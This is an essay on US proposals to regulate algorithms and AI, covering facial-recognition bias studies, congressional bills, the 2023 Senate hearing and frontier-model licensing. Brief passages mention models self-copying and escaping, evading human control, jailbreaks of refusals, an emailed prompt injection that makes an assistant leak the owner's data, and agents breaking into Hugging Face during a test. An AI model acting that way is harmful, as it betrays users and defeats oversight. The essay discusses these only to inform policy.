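In "Federal Search Commission?" (2008), the law professors Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale feared that a search engine could push a business down its results, or its own services up, without anyone noticing. Pasquale's testimony to a House task force that July, *Internet Nondiscrimination Principles for Competition Policy Online* (2008), gave the example of YouTube, which Google had bought. If YouTube's videos ranked above those of rival sites, users could not tell whether this was because the videos were popular or because Google owned YouTube, so they would have no reason to switch to another search engine. Pasquale expected that a commission like the Federal Communications Commission would eventually be necessary. In the meantime, he wanted some outsiders to be able to inspect how search engines rank their results.

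The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines*, objected that there was little evidence of search engines doing this. The FTC investigated Google but closed the case in January 2013 without requiring neutral rankings, according to Crane's *After Search Neutrality*. Better evidence came in 2017, when the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. The Commission used ordinary competition law, however, so the case supports Pasquale's account of the harm more than his call for a new body.

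Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. In a London lecture the next year, he said it should review important algorithms as well as investigate their failures, according to Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*. Shneiderman's slides for the lecture, *Algorithmic Accountability* (2017), list subpoena power and the power to enforce recommendations. The transportation board has subpoena power but cannot enforce its recommendations.

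Shneiderman later became more flexible about the form the board should take. In 2019 he suggested that it might be a team of specialists who joined other agencies' investigations, GeekWire reported. He also wanted "a flight data recorder for every algorithm", so that investigators would have a record to examine. In *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?*, Shneiderman (2023) asked whether existing agencies, accounting firms or insurers could do the job.

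Investigators can start work only once they know something has gone wrong. A plane crash is obvious, but a woman whose job application is rejected by a program may never learn that a program was involved, or that it rejects women more often than men. Such discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares results for many people.

### Measuring the errors

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) compared error rates by skin tone and sex for three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 percent of the time. For darker-skinned women, their error rates were 20.8, 34.5 and 34.7 percent, according to MIT News. Two of the programs were wrong about more than 46 percent of the women with the darkest skin, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

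In December 2019 NIST published tests of facial recognition, which is a different task from guessing someone's sex. The tests covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18.27 million photographs from government databases. In one test, the software had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, as it does when checking a passport. It wrongly matched different people at higher rates when they were Asian or African American than when they were white, often 10 to 100 times higher, depending on the algorithm.

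In another test, the software searched a database of police photographs for a match, as it might for a suspect. False matches, which could lead to false accusations, were most frequent for African American women. But some of the most accurate algorithms showed no large differences between groups, and some algorithms developed in Asia performed about equally well on Asian and white faces in the passport-style test. Better software could therefore remove much of the gap.

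The industry emphasised this progress. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* attributes most errors to poor images and notes that the best algorithms failed to find a match only about 0.1 percent of the time. But that figure covers only missed matches. Software that rarely misses a match can still identify the wrong person, and that kind of error varied most between demographic groups.

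Error rates also depend on where people use the software. In NIST's tests, some systems wrongly matched fewer than one in 10,000 random pairs of people, but more than 30 in 10,000 pairs of the same sex, age group and national origin. Suppose a shop compares 1,000 visitors a day with a list of 20 suspected shoplifters, making 20,000 comparisons. At one error in 10,000, it would expect two false alarms a day. If the visitors and suspects all shared those traits, it would expect at least 60.

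### Approving the product and the place

Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues concluded in *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild* (2020) that no standard test could show a system to be safe everywhere. Like Tutt, they based their solution on the FDA's approval of drugs for stated uses. Buolamwini was one of the four authors, and her organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, received the grant that paid for the work.

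A maker of facial recognition software would similarly have to state whom the software was meant to analyse, who would operate it, where, in what light, with what image quality and for which decisions. The maker would also list prohibited uses. The paper suggested that Congress could make it illegal to use the software outside its intended uses. It also suggested that a safe system should report when an image was too poor to judge, instead of giving a result anyway.

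Tutt's agency would have covered algorithms of every kind. Learned-Miller and colleagues dealt only with faces, because AI as a whole was harder to define, but hoped that others would copy their approach. They would have sorted uses by risk:

| Risk | Examples | Likely oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Sorting personal photographs; adding digital accessories to a face | General public tests might be enough |
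| Medium | Renewing a driver's licence; unlocking a phone | Compulsory records of errors and harms |
| High | Searching a felony database for a suspect; judging whether someone is suitable for a job | The same records, evidence from real conditions, and approval of each place of use |

The last requirement is modelled on prescriptions, which doctors write for one patient at a time. The office might approve a system for shops in general, and someone would then have to approve its use in a particular shop. Police body cameras might need product approval, approval by the affected communities, and certification of each officer who used them.

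Learned-Miller and colleagues did not settle who would take the doctor's place. A doctor has medical training and a duty to the patient, but a shop owner or police chief has no such duty to the people whose faces the system scans. A federal office might also have to review thousands of shops and police forces. The FDA allows many medical devices onto the market because they resemble an older one, and in 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine recommended replacing this route because it did not establish that a device was safe. Learned-Miller and colleagues wanted to use similar comparisons to save time, which could let a new system inherit an older one's faults.

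The paper's detailed example was a pharmacy kiosk that would photograph people who agreed to be screened, look for signs of an overactive thyroid, and email the person's doctor if it found any. A false alarm could cause anxiety or bias the doctor towards a wrong diagnosis, while a missed case could leave someone believing they were healthy. The paper provisionally rated the kiosk medium risk, partly because many of its users might otherwise not be screened. The manufacturer would still have to show that it worked across a wide range of people.

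The kiosk example also supports the case against a new office, because the FDA can already review software that screens for a disease. Oversight of police use was weaker, since no federal regulator checked the facial recognition products that police bought. Learned-Miller and colleagues took no position on where in government the office should be. They rejected an industry body because business priorities would not always match the public's.

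### Why most bills used existing bodies

Many campaigners wanted the government to stop using facial recognition, not to approve it. A moratorium bill, introduced in 2020 and again in June 2021, would have banned federal use and restricted grants to state and local police who kept using it. At a House hearing in July 2021, Robert Williams, a Black man from Michigan, described being arrested after software mistook him for a shoplifter. Williams endorsed the bill, according to Common Dreams (2021). The article also quoted the campaigner Evan Greer, who complained that talk of "oversight" came from lobbyists opposed to the moratorium.

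Buolamwini had also signed a letter asking President Biden for a federal moratorium, according to Kate Ruane, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union. The two proposals were compatible, since a moratorium could have lasted until the federal office was ready. Learned-Miller and colleagues saw temporary bans as a way to gain time, but worried that legislators would have to reassemble their experts each time a ban expired. But a ban does not require officials to judge which products are safe, so legislators who wanted a ban had little reason to design an office.

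Other bills each covered a single use of facial recognition and left enforcement to existing authorities. The Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act of 2019 would have required companies to obtain consent, enforced by the FTC and state attorneys general. The No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act would have kept the technology out of most federally funded public housing, which the housing department already oversaw. The Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act would have required federal agents to get a court order for prolonged tracking. Learned-Miller and colleagues thought this piecemeal approach left most uses uncovered. It spared the sponsors the cost of a new agency and arguments about which powers existing agencies would lose.

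The Algorithmic Accountability Act was much broader but still relied on the FTC. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced versions of it in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Each would have directed the FTC to make large companies assess the automated systems they used for important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The 2019 bill generally covered companies with annual revenue above $50 million or data on more than a million people. These companies would have had to correct any problems they found but could have kept the assessments secret.

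The 2022 and 2023 versions would have required companies to send annual summaries to the FTC. The FTC would have published some of the information so that consumers and researchers could see where companies used such systems. The FTC would also have gained a Bureau of Technology and about 75 extra staff. An employer that ranked job applicants with software would have had to test it for accuracy and differences between groups, before and after starting to use it. The employer would not have needed the FTC's approval to use the software, but the FTC could have sued if the employer failed to test it.

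Two other sets of bills would have created new agencies:

| Bill | Introduced | Who would enforce it | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | 2019, 2022, 2023 | FTC | Compulsory self-assessment |
| Data Protection Act | 2020, 2021 | New Data Protection Agency under one director | Rules on personal data and scrutiny of high-risk uses |
| Digital Platform Commission Act | 2022, 2023 | New five-member commission | Rules and audits for the largest platforms |

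Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sponsored the Data Protection Act, argued that virtually every other advanced economy already had an independent data protection agency. The 2021 version of her bill classed automated decisions about people and the use of biometric data to identify them as high-risk practices, so the proposed agency could have dealt with both hiring software and facial recognition. It could have required companies to assess these practices in advance and evaluate their effects later.

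Senator Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act was mainly about companies such as Google and Facebook. When Bennet reintroduced it in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, he widened it to cover AI systems that generate content. Peter Welch, who later argued for such a commission at the hearing where Calo testified, co-sponsored the bill.

Personal data and online platforms cross the boundaries between existing agencies, which is one reason to create a new agency. Another is that the FTC's general procedure for writing rules against unfair practices is very slow. But Congress can give the FTC a faster procedure for a particular subject, as the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have done. Congress did not pass any of these bills.

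### Whether existing law is enough

On 25 April 2023 the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) issued a joint statement saying that their existing powers applied to automated systems as they did to other practices. Lina Khan, the FTC chair, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

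The four agencies described what they had already done. The consumer bureau had told lenders that they must give specific reasons for refusing credit, however complex their software. The Justice Department had argued in court that fair housing law covered tenant-screening software. The EEOC had explained how disability law applied to hiring software, and the FTC had made companies destroy algorithms built with improperly collected data.

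Their statement gave opponents of a new agency a strong argument, although it was not itself an argument against one. IBM opposed a new agency at a Senate hearing the next month. Refusing someone a job because of their race is illegal whether a person or a program makes the decision. The existing agencies also have investigators, lawyers and decades of court rulings to rely on.

Two cases from 2023 show what these agencies could do. In August the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 after the EEOC alleged that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In December the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It alleged that staff had followed, searched or accused customers because of false matches, which were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas.

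The same cases show the limits of acting only after harm has occurred. Rite Aid used the technology in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020, so the ban came more than three years after the company stopped. The iTutorGroup case came to light because an applicant applied twice with different dates of birth and got an interview only with the later one. Few rejected applicants would think to do this.

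The law also has gaps. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not use its main route to federal court to recover money for consumers, which left it with slower alternatives. Laws against discrimination don't help people whom an accurate system tracks to a protest. Learned-Miller and colleagues included surveillance and missing consent among their reasons for an office, so their case would hold even if the software worked equally well on everyone.

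These are good arguments for new duties on companies and stronger powers for regulators, but weaker ones for a new agency. Compulsory assessments like those in the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have made discrimination easier to find, and the FTC could have collected them. A new office would be more useful where no existing agency is responsible, as with facial recognition products for the police.

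### Enforcement since 2025

The objection that existing law is enough depends on officials enforcing it, and since January 2025 the federal government has retreated from much of that enforcement. President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the EEOC that month, leaving it without a quorum until October. The agency also removed its AI guidance from its website.

The largest change concerns disparate impact, the legal principle that a rule can be discriminatory, even unintentionally, if it excludes one group more than another without good reason. A hiring program that never sees an applicant's race might still favour postcodes where few Black people live. Software often discriminates this way, because few employers would tell a program to reject people by race. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give such cases the lowest priority. In September the EEOC told its staff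 to close the disparate impact complaints it was still investigating, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own rules on disparate impact for organisations that receive federal money.

The administration tried to dismiss most of the consumer bureau's staff in April 2025, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents the next month. The FTC has continued to bring cases against companies that exaggerate what their AI products can do. But under the White House's AI plan of July 2025, the FTC had to review earlier orders that might burden AI development. In December it cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing tool it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews.

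Congress did not repeal the civil rights laws, and people can still sue under them. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed applicants over 40 to pursue a joint case against Workday, whose software screens job applications for many employers. In July Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender over its use of automated underwriting. Private plaintiffs and states can therefore do some of the enforcement, though private plaintiffs have a much harder time than a federal agency getting a company's records before they sue.

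Supporters of a new agency can point to this retreat as proof that the existing agencies were not enough. But the president could probably dismiss the head of a new agency too, especially since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the FTC. Some weaknesses of federal agencies also predate the retreat. Georgetown Law's *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (2026) lists inaction and unequal access to officials among the problems that the current attack on those agencies has made worse.

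An agency's type of power matters more than its age. Companies can do as they like when an agency that only investigates past harm stops working. But if an agency must approve new products, none can be sold when it stops working, so companies have a reason to want it properly staffed. A hostile president could still appoint officials who approved everything, but they would have to record each approval, and an opponent might challenge it in court.

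### Licensing because of discrimination

Pasquale returned to the subject fifteen years after the search commission article. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, argued that regulators had relied too much on acting after harm occurred, and that vulnerable people often had no remedy. They wanted developers of high-risk AI to prove before release that a system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. To get a licence, the developer of a hiring program would have to produce evidence that it does not discriminate, whereas under existing law a rejected applicant usually has to find evidence that it does.

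That evidence would depend on the definition of discrimination. Suppose a program predicts which tenants will fail to pay their rent. In group A, 50 of 100 people would fail to pay, and in group B, 20 of 100 would. In each group, the program flags 80 percent of the non-payers, and 80 percent of the people it flags are non-payers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-payers it flags | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
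| Reliable tenants it flags by mistake | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |
| Share of reliable tenants it flags | 20 percent | 5 percent |

The program is equally accurate for both groups by two measures, but a reliable tenant in group A is four times as likely to lose a home. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this conflict is unavoidable when the groups' underlying rates differ and the predictions are imperfect. A licensing agency would have to decide which measure matters most. Courts face the same choice in lawsuits, but an agency could make it publicly and before anyone lost a home.

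Malgieri and Pasquale's requirement that a system be appropriate would also let the agency refuse one that made mistakes equally often for every group. It could, for example, reject software that claimed to judge job applicants' characters from their faces. Whether a system needed a licence would depend on its purpose, regardless of how much computing power its developer had used. A small program for screening tenants would need one, while a far more capable model would not unless someone used it for high-risk decisions.

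## The proposals to license frontier models, 2023

Malgieri and Pasquale had proposed licensing AI systems according to their purpose. In May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to license models according to their capability instead. By September, Microsoft had backed the idea, a group of researchers had worked out much of the detail, and two senators had made it central to a legislative plan.

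### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of a software clone of his voice reading words that ChatGPT had written. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records the session.

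Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and withdraw the licence from companies that broke its safety standards. The standards would include tests of whether a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

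Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He did not want it for the models of 2023, so the rule would have put little immediate burden on OpenAI's own products.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should set the threshold for requiring a licence. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though officials would have to change it as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. But a company can't test a model's abilities until the model is at least partly trained, so a licence to develop a model would probably have to rely on compute, even if a licence to release one did not.

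Marcus wanted a cabinet-level organisation and a safety review like the FDA's before any company released a system to 100 million people. After release, a monitoring agency would watch the system and could recall it. He would have let research continue, and suggested that companies could first release a system to a million or 10 million people. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000, a release to a million people would produce about ten cases, compared with a thousand among 100 million. A small release would be less useful against deliberate misuse, since one skilled criminal could do great harm.

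Montgomery argued for "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest. She said that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that waiting for a new agency could delay action on present harms. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, found it hard to understand how such an important technology could need no agency. Under questioning, Montgomery accepted that some AI tools might need a licence. She also told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency later, so IBM's objection was partly about timing.

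Hirono pointed out a weakness in regulating by use. The same model can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud, and its developer cannot know in advance which one a customer will ask for. Montgomery's approach works better for a bank that buys software to judge loan applications, because the bank knows the purpose and is already legally responsible for discrimination.

The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham, Booker, Richard Durbin and Peter Welch among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. Graham wanted licences like those for nuclear power plants and thought the threat of losing a licence would make companies careful. Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. He also noted that an American agency would have no authority over models from abroad. Altman replied that the United States could use its influence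 over the supply of advanced chips to set international standards.

Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was more doubtful. He said the interests an agency regulates usually end up controlling it, and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue its makers. Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for example on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley thought the threat of a $100 billion lawsuit would influence a company long before a verdict.

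Blumenthal worried that a new agency would lack money and expertise. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around" them unless the agencies had their own scientists. Earlier in the hearing, Kennedy had unintentionally illustrated how hard an agency would be to staff when he asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job but would be happy to recommend other people.

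### Microsoft's blueprint

Nine days later Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It proposed that courts and existing agencies deal with applications, such as a program that screens job applicants. A new agency would license the highly capable models behind those applications, and the data centres that ran the models would need licences too.

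Developers would notify the agency before a large training run, assess the risks, test the model before release and monitor it afterwards. Data centre operators would have to know who their customers were, much as banks must. Microsoft also wanted "safety brakes" on AI systems that controlled infrastructure such as electricity grids.

The data centre licence was the most useful addition to Altman's plan. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so an agency that supervised data centres could notice a company that had not applied for a licence. The data centre licence would also have regulated a business in which Microsoft was already one of the few leaders and could easily afford to comply.

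Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had echoed Altman's message. The article argued that licensing alone would not be effective oversight, especially if it covered only systems above a certain scale. Microsoft's proposed division of the work partly meets that objection, since existing law would still apply to weaker systems. But if a hospital's chatbot recommended the wrong dose, the new agency and the FDA would have to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in the hospital's product.

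### Why frontier models seemed to need their own rules

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed case for licensing. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could threaten public safety, for example by helping an untrained person make a biological weapon or by evading human control. They did not think the models then on sale had reached that level, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

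The argument for licensing began with the concern that new abilities are hard to predict. As developers add compute and data, a model's overall error rate falls smoothly, but its success at a particular task can rise suddenly. Researchers had seen such jumps in arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

Other researchers had called these jumps a mirage created by the scoring, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit number and counts only perfect answers. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole number right about 3 percent of the time. At 90 percent accuracy per digit, its score rises to 59 percent, and at 99 percent it reaches 95 percent.

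Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, are often the ones that matter. Researchers also seldom know in advance which gradually changing measure will predict a sudden change in another. The reply is convincing for regulation, because officials who lack a reliable early measure for every dangerous ability can't forecast all the dangers and have to keep testing during and after training.

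A model can also become more capable after release. Users found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and developers have connected models to calculators and search engines. A test at release therefore measures only the abilities testers draw out with the tools they have.

Even a known danger can be hard to contain once the public has access to a model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways round the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send the attacker the owner's private data. In other cases the request itself looks harmless. A propagandist who wants persuasive text for a disinformation campaign may make the same request as a company that wants it for a staff newsletter.

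Advanced models also spread beyond their developers. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but using it cost far less, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one. In February 2023 Meta shared a model called LLaMA with approved researchers, and within a week users had posted it on several websites. Rivals can also build comparable models themselves. DeepMind had apparently built a model better than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

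The example of Alpaca, a Stanford model, is weaker. Its makers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, whose style turned out to be easier to copy than its abilities. The paper concedes in a footnote that the method did not match the original model.

Together these problems are an argument for regulating a model while a company builds it, when the company releases it, and afterwards. Rules for hospitals or power stations would not stop a criminal who used a general-purpose model at home. Rules that began at release would miss theft and failures inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which supports the last point because the harm came before any release.

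### Standards, information and enforcement

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation. The first was a process for writing safety standards that involved AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives. The second was a way to give regulators information, through registration, compulsory reports, audits and whistleblower protection. The third was a way to make companies follow the standards.

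The standards would cover what a company does with its test results as well as the tests themselves. Outside experts would examine the model, and the decision to release it would depend on the risk they and the company found:

| Assessed risk | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that can read and summarise research as well as a person but has no new ideas | Limits on who receives a copy, and close monitoring for perhaps a year |
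| Severe risk from some uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which viruses would escape them | Identity checks on users, bans on some uses and tested safeguards |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture | No release, protection against theft and possibly deletion |

The company would repeat a shorter version of the assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and move the model to another row if new evidence justified it. This is possible when people use a model through its developer's website, but not when they have downloaded their own copies.

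Anderljung and colleagues compared three approaches to enforcement. Voluntary certification would help establish good practice but was unlikely to be enough. An authority with power to investigate and fine companies would be stronger, but it would punish mistakes after they happened, while licensing would let officials prevent them. Like Altman, they thought licensing might be too heavy a burden on the models of 2023. They would reserve it for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that weaker rules could not control.

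They favoured a licence for wide release and perhaps another for development, because of the risks before release. To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it could protect the model from theft and had assessed the model's risks before training it. American law already has some similar rules. Makers of experimental aircraft need special certificates to fly them, and laboratories that handle certain dangerous germs must register and accept inspections.

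The paper does not say which agency should do this. In a footnote, it calls the choice between new and existing agencies very important but leaves it open. The year's best-developed licensing proposal therefore did not include the new agency that Altman and Marcus proposed, though it described most of the work such an agency would do.

### Little debt to the earlier proposals

Anderljung and colleagues list 286 references, none of them to Calo, Tutt or Scherer. The transcript of the May hearing does not mention the three either, although the review Marcus proposed resembles Tutt's agency and both men modeled their proposals on the FDA.

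The references suggest other origins. Many are to technical work on how models improve with scale and how they might deceive or escape their users. Others concern drugs, banking and aviation. A third group comes from algorithmic accountability, including studies of audits that Joy Buolamwini co-wrote and the 2022 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The list also includes the regulatory markets proposal that Hadfield, one of the 24 authors, wrote with Clark. That proposal cited Scherer, so there is a weak, indirect link to his work.

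The missing citations suggest that the 2023 proposals arose independently of robot law rather than reviving it, though their authors may have read the earlier work. People facing a technology they considered dangerous turned to the same familiar examples. As a result, the new debate began without some lessons from the old one, such as Scherer's point that a regulator may be unable to identify everyone who contributes to a system.

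### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their plan on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The plan was a one-page outline for a law, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year.

The senators proposed licensing developers of both "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition, according to the wording quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). OpenAI and a small company selling face-matching software to shops would thus have applied to the same regulator. The proposal combined Altman's licence for powerful models with the licence Malgieri and Pasquale wanted for high-risk uses. It also went further than Altman by including GPT-4,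 since he wanted to license only more capable systems.

An independent oversight body would issue the licences and audit the companies that applied. To qualify, a company would register information about its model and maintain programmes for managing risk, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. It would also have to test the model before release, according to Infradapt's *Senators Call for Government Oversight and Licensing of ChatGPT-Level AI* (2023). The body's staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, which partly addressed Hawley's fear of capture. The body's independence would be harder to secure today, after the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the FTC.

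The plan also allowed the lawsuits Hawley wanted. According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, people could sue companies whose AI breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other harms. The law would state that Section 230, the federal liability shield for online platforms, does not cover AI. Other parts of the plan called for export controls, public information about training data, and protection for children.

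Combining a licence with lawsuits made sense because a regulator can act before anyone is hurt, and a victim can sue even if the regulator has become too friendly with the industry. But the senators left open whether a licensed company could defend itself in court by saying that the government had approved its model. Scherer had offered companies that kind of benefit, and they would probably have asked for it here.

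Groups with different concerns supported the plan. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, written with the youth organisation Encode Justice, backed a similar tiered licensing system and rejected having to choose between addressing present harms and preventing future catastrophes. In March, the institute had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that its executive director had told a House committee in June that a new agency might be needed to license AI software.

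The senators' outline did not become law. Their next joint plan for overseeing advanced AI, a 2025 bill, assigned mandatory testing to an existing federal department.

### Who would benefit from a licence

The capture Hawley feared could also affect competition. In June 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* in AI as Normal Technology, with the subtitle "Non-proliferation only benefits incumbents". They compared licensing to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because it would let only approved organisations build the most advanced models. On this view, licensing gives a company that already leads the industry a government barrier against its rivals.

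Even an honest regulator could have this effect. Suppose testing, legal advice and security for a licence cost $5 million. That would add 5 percent to the costs of a company spending $100 million on training, and 50 percent to those of a rival that could build a similar model for $10 million. The less a rival needs to spend on training, the more the rule weakens its cost advantage.

At the hearing, Altman said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, not on small companies or independent researchers, and Marcus warned that a rule could look like action but only keep out smaller firms. Anderljung and colleagues proposed government subsidies for small developers, waiting periods before officials could take industry jobs, and independent experts to advise the regulator.

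A threshold meets part of the objection, because a company building a small product would never need a licence. It helps less with a company that wants to compete at the frontier, which would need a licence just as it became a serious rival. Altman told Booker that having few companies at the frontier had both benefits and dangers, and that one benefit was having fewer to watch. A number of companies small enough to be convenient for a safety regulator may be too small for healthy competition.

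The companies' support for licensing is weak evidence about their motives. They might have wanted to exclude rivals, feared the technology, or hoped to shape a rule they considered inevitable. Marcus, who sat beside Altman and had criticised OpenAI in his testimony, said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was apparent. But sincere people can support an unfair rule, so Kapoor and Narayanan's objection would apply even if every executive meant well.

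### Open models

A developer releases an open model by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Altman praised open-source developers and wanted regulation to leave room for them. Anderljung and colleagues called open release an important public good because it lowers costs and lets academics study large models, but they thought developers should withhold dangerous frontier models until release was safe.

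A licensing agency can withdraw an open model's licence but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. If testers find a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer of a closed model can add safeguards or shut it down, while the developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. An agency that took recall seriously would therefore be more reluctant to approve open models than closed ones with the same abilities.

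Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting models trained with less than 10^26 operations, an amount of computing they estimated would cost roughly $100 million or more. But someone could download an open model just below this threshold and train it further until the total exceeded it. To close this gap, they proposed minimal requirements for open models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold, so the exemption would not fully protect open developers.

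That would have moved the line from 10^26 to 10^25 or 10^24 for open developers only. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released openly in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. It would have faced the extra requirements, while a closed model of the same size would have been exempt. The burden would have depended on what those requirements were. Reporting a test result is easy, but a duty to guarantee that nobody could make the model dangerous would amount to a ban.

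Supporters of open models can also argue that outsiders find faults that a developer misses. Kapoor and Narayanan worried that concentrating AI in a few companies would worsen security weaknesses. If thousands of products depend on one model, an attack that works on that model may work on all of them. The argument for open models is strongest for ordinary flaws, which users can report and developers can repair. It is weaker for a model that gives reliable instructions for a weapon, because nobody can repair the copies that criminals already have.

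### Whether anyone could enforce it

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that a licensing rule would be unenforceable. Large training runs were visible in 2023 because they needed rare chips and a lot of money, but both the chips and the methods keep improving. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halved every year, a model that cost $100 million would cost about $3 million after five years and less than $100,000 after ten. A regulator could then license the newest models but could not stop people from getting models as capable as those of a decade earlier.

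Anderljung and colleagues accepted much of this. Their proposal assumed that advanced models would remain expensive, and they wrote that regulators might have to concentrate on misuse and on defences if millions of people could build one. They suggested lowering the threshold automatically as methods improved, which would cover more efficient models but also ever smaller developers. So the dispute is partly about the value of delay. A delay of several years could be valuable if governments used it to prepare, for instance by repairing vulnerable software, but much less so otherwise.

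The claims that licensing would be unenforceable and that it would crush competition are in some tension, because a rule that everyone could ignore would hardly hurt OpenAI's rivals. Both can still be partly true, because honest companies would obey and criminals would not. Even then, the rule would reduce the number of people with access to a dangerous model, and police could investigate anyone who used one without permission, since that would be an offence.

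*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Neel Guha and colleagues, questioned whether officials could run a licensing system. Engineers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues something other than what people intended, and Guha and colleagues thought AI rules could be misaligned too, by using tools that do not achieve their stated purpose. They examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warned that licensing might be infeasible and might concentrate the market. A single "super-regulator" could also duplicate or contradict the work of the many agencies that already had some authority over AI.

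One of their points is that terms such as "dangerous capabilities" require political judgements as well as measurements. Altman's example of a threshold, a model that can influence people's beliefs, would require such a judgement. An advertising program and an election campaign's chatbot both try to influence beliefs, and officials would have to decide when success became dangerous. A party in power might decide differently about its own campaign.

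Guha and colleagues recommended reports of harmful incidents and audits by outside firms under government supervision, so that officials could learn about the risks and check companies' claims without hiring an enormous staff. Anderljung and colleagues wanted similar reports and audits, and agreed that tests for dangerous abilities were immature. They differed mainly in thinking that the government should eventually have the power to refuse permission.

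Rules in one country might also push developers to another. Anderljung and colleagues proposed regulating the models people in a country could use, wherever companies had trained them. A company that wanted American customers would then have a reason to comply. This would work for a foreign company selling chatbot subscriptions, but not for a model that anyone could download from a foreign website.

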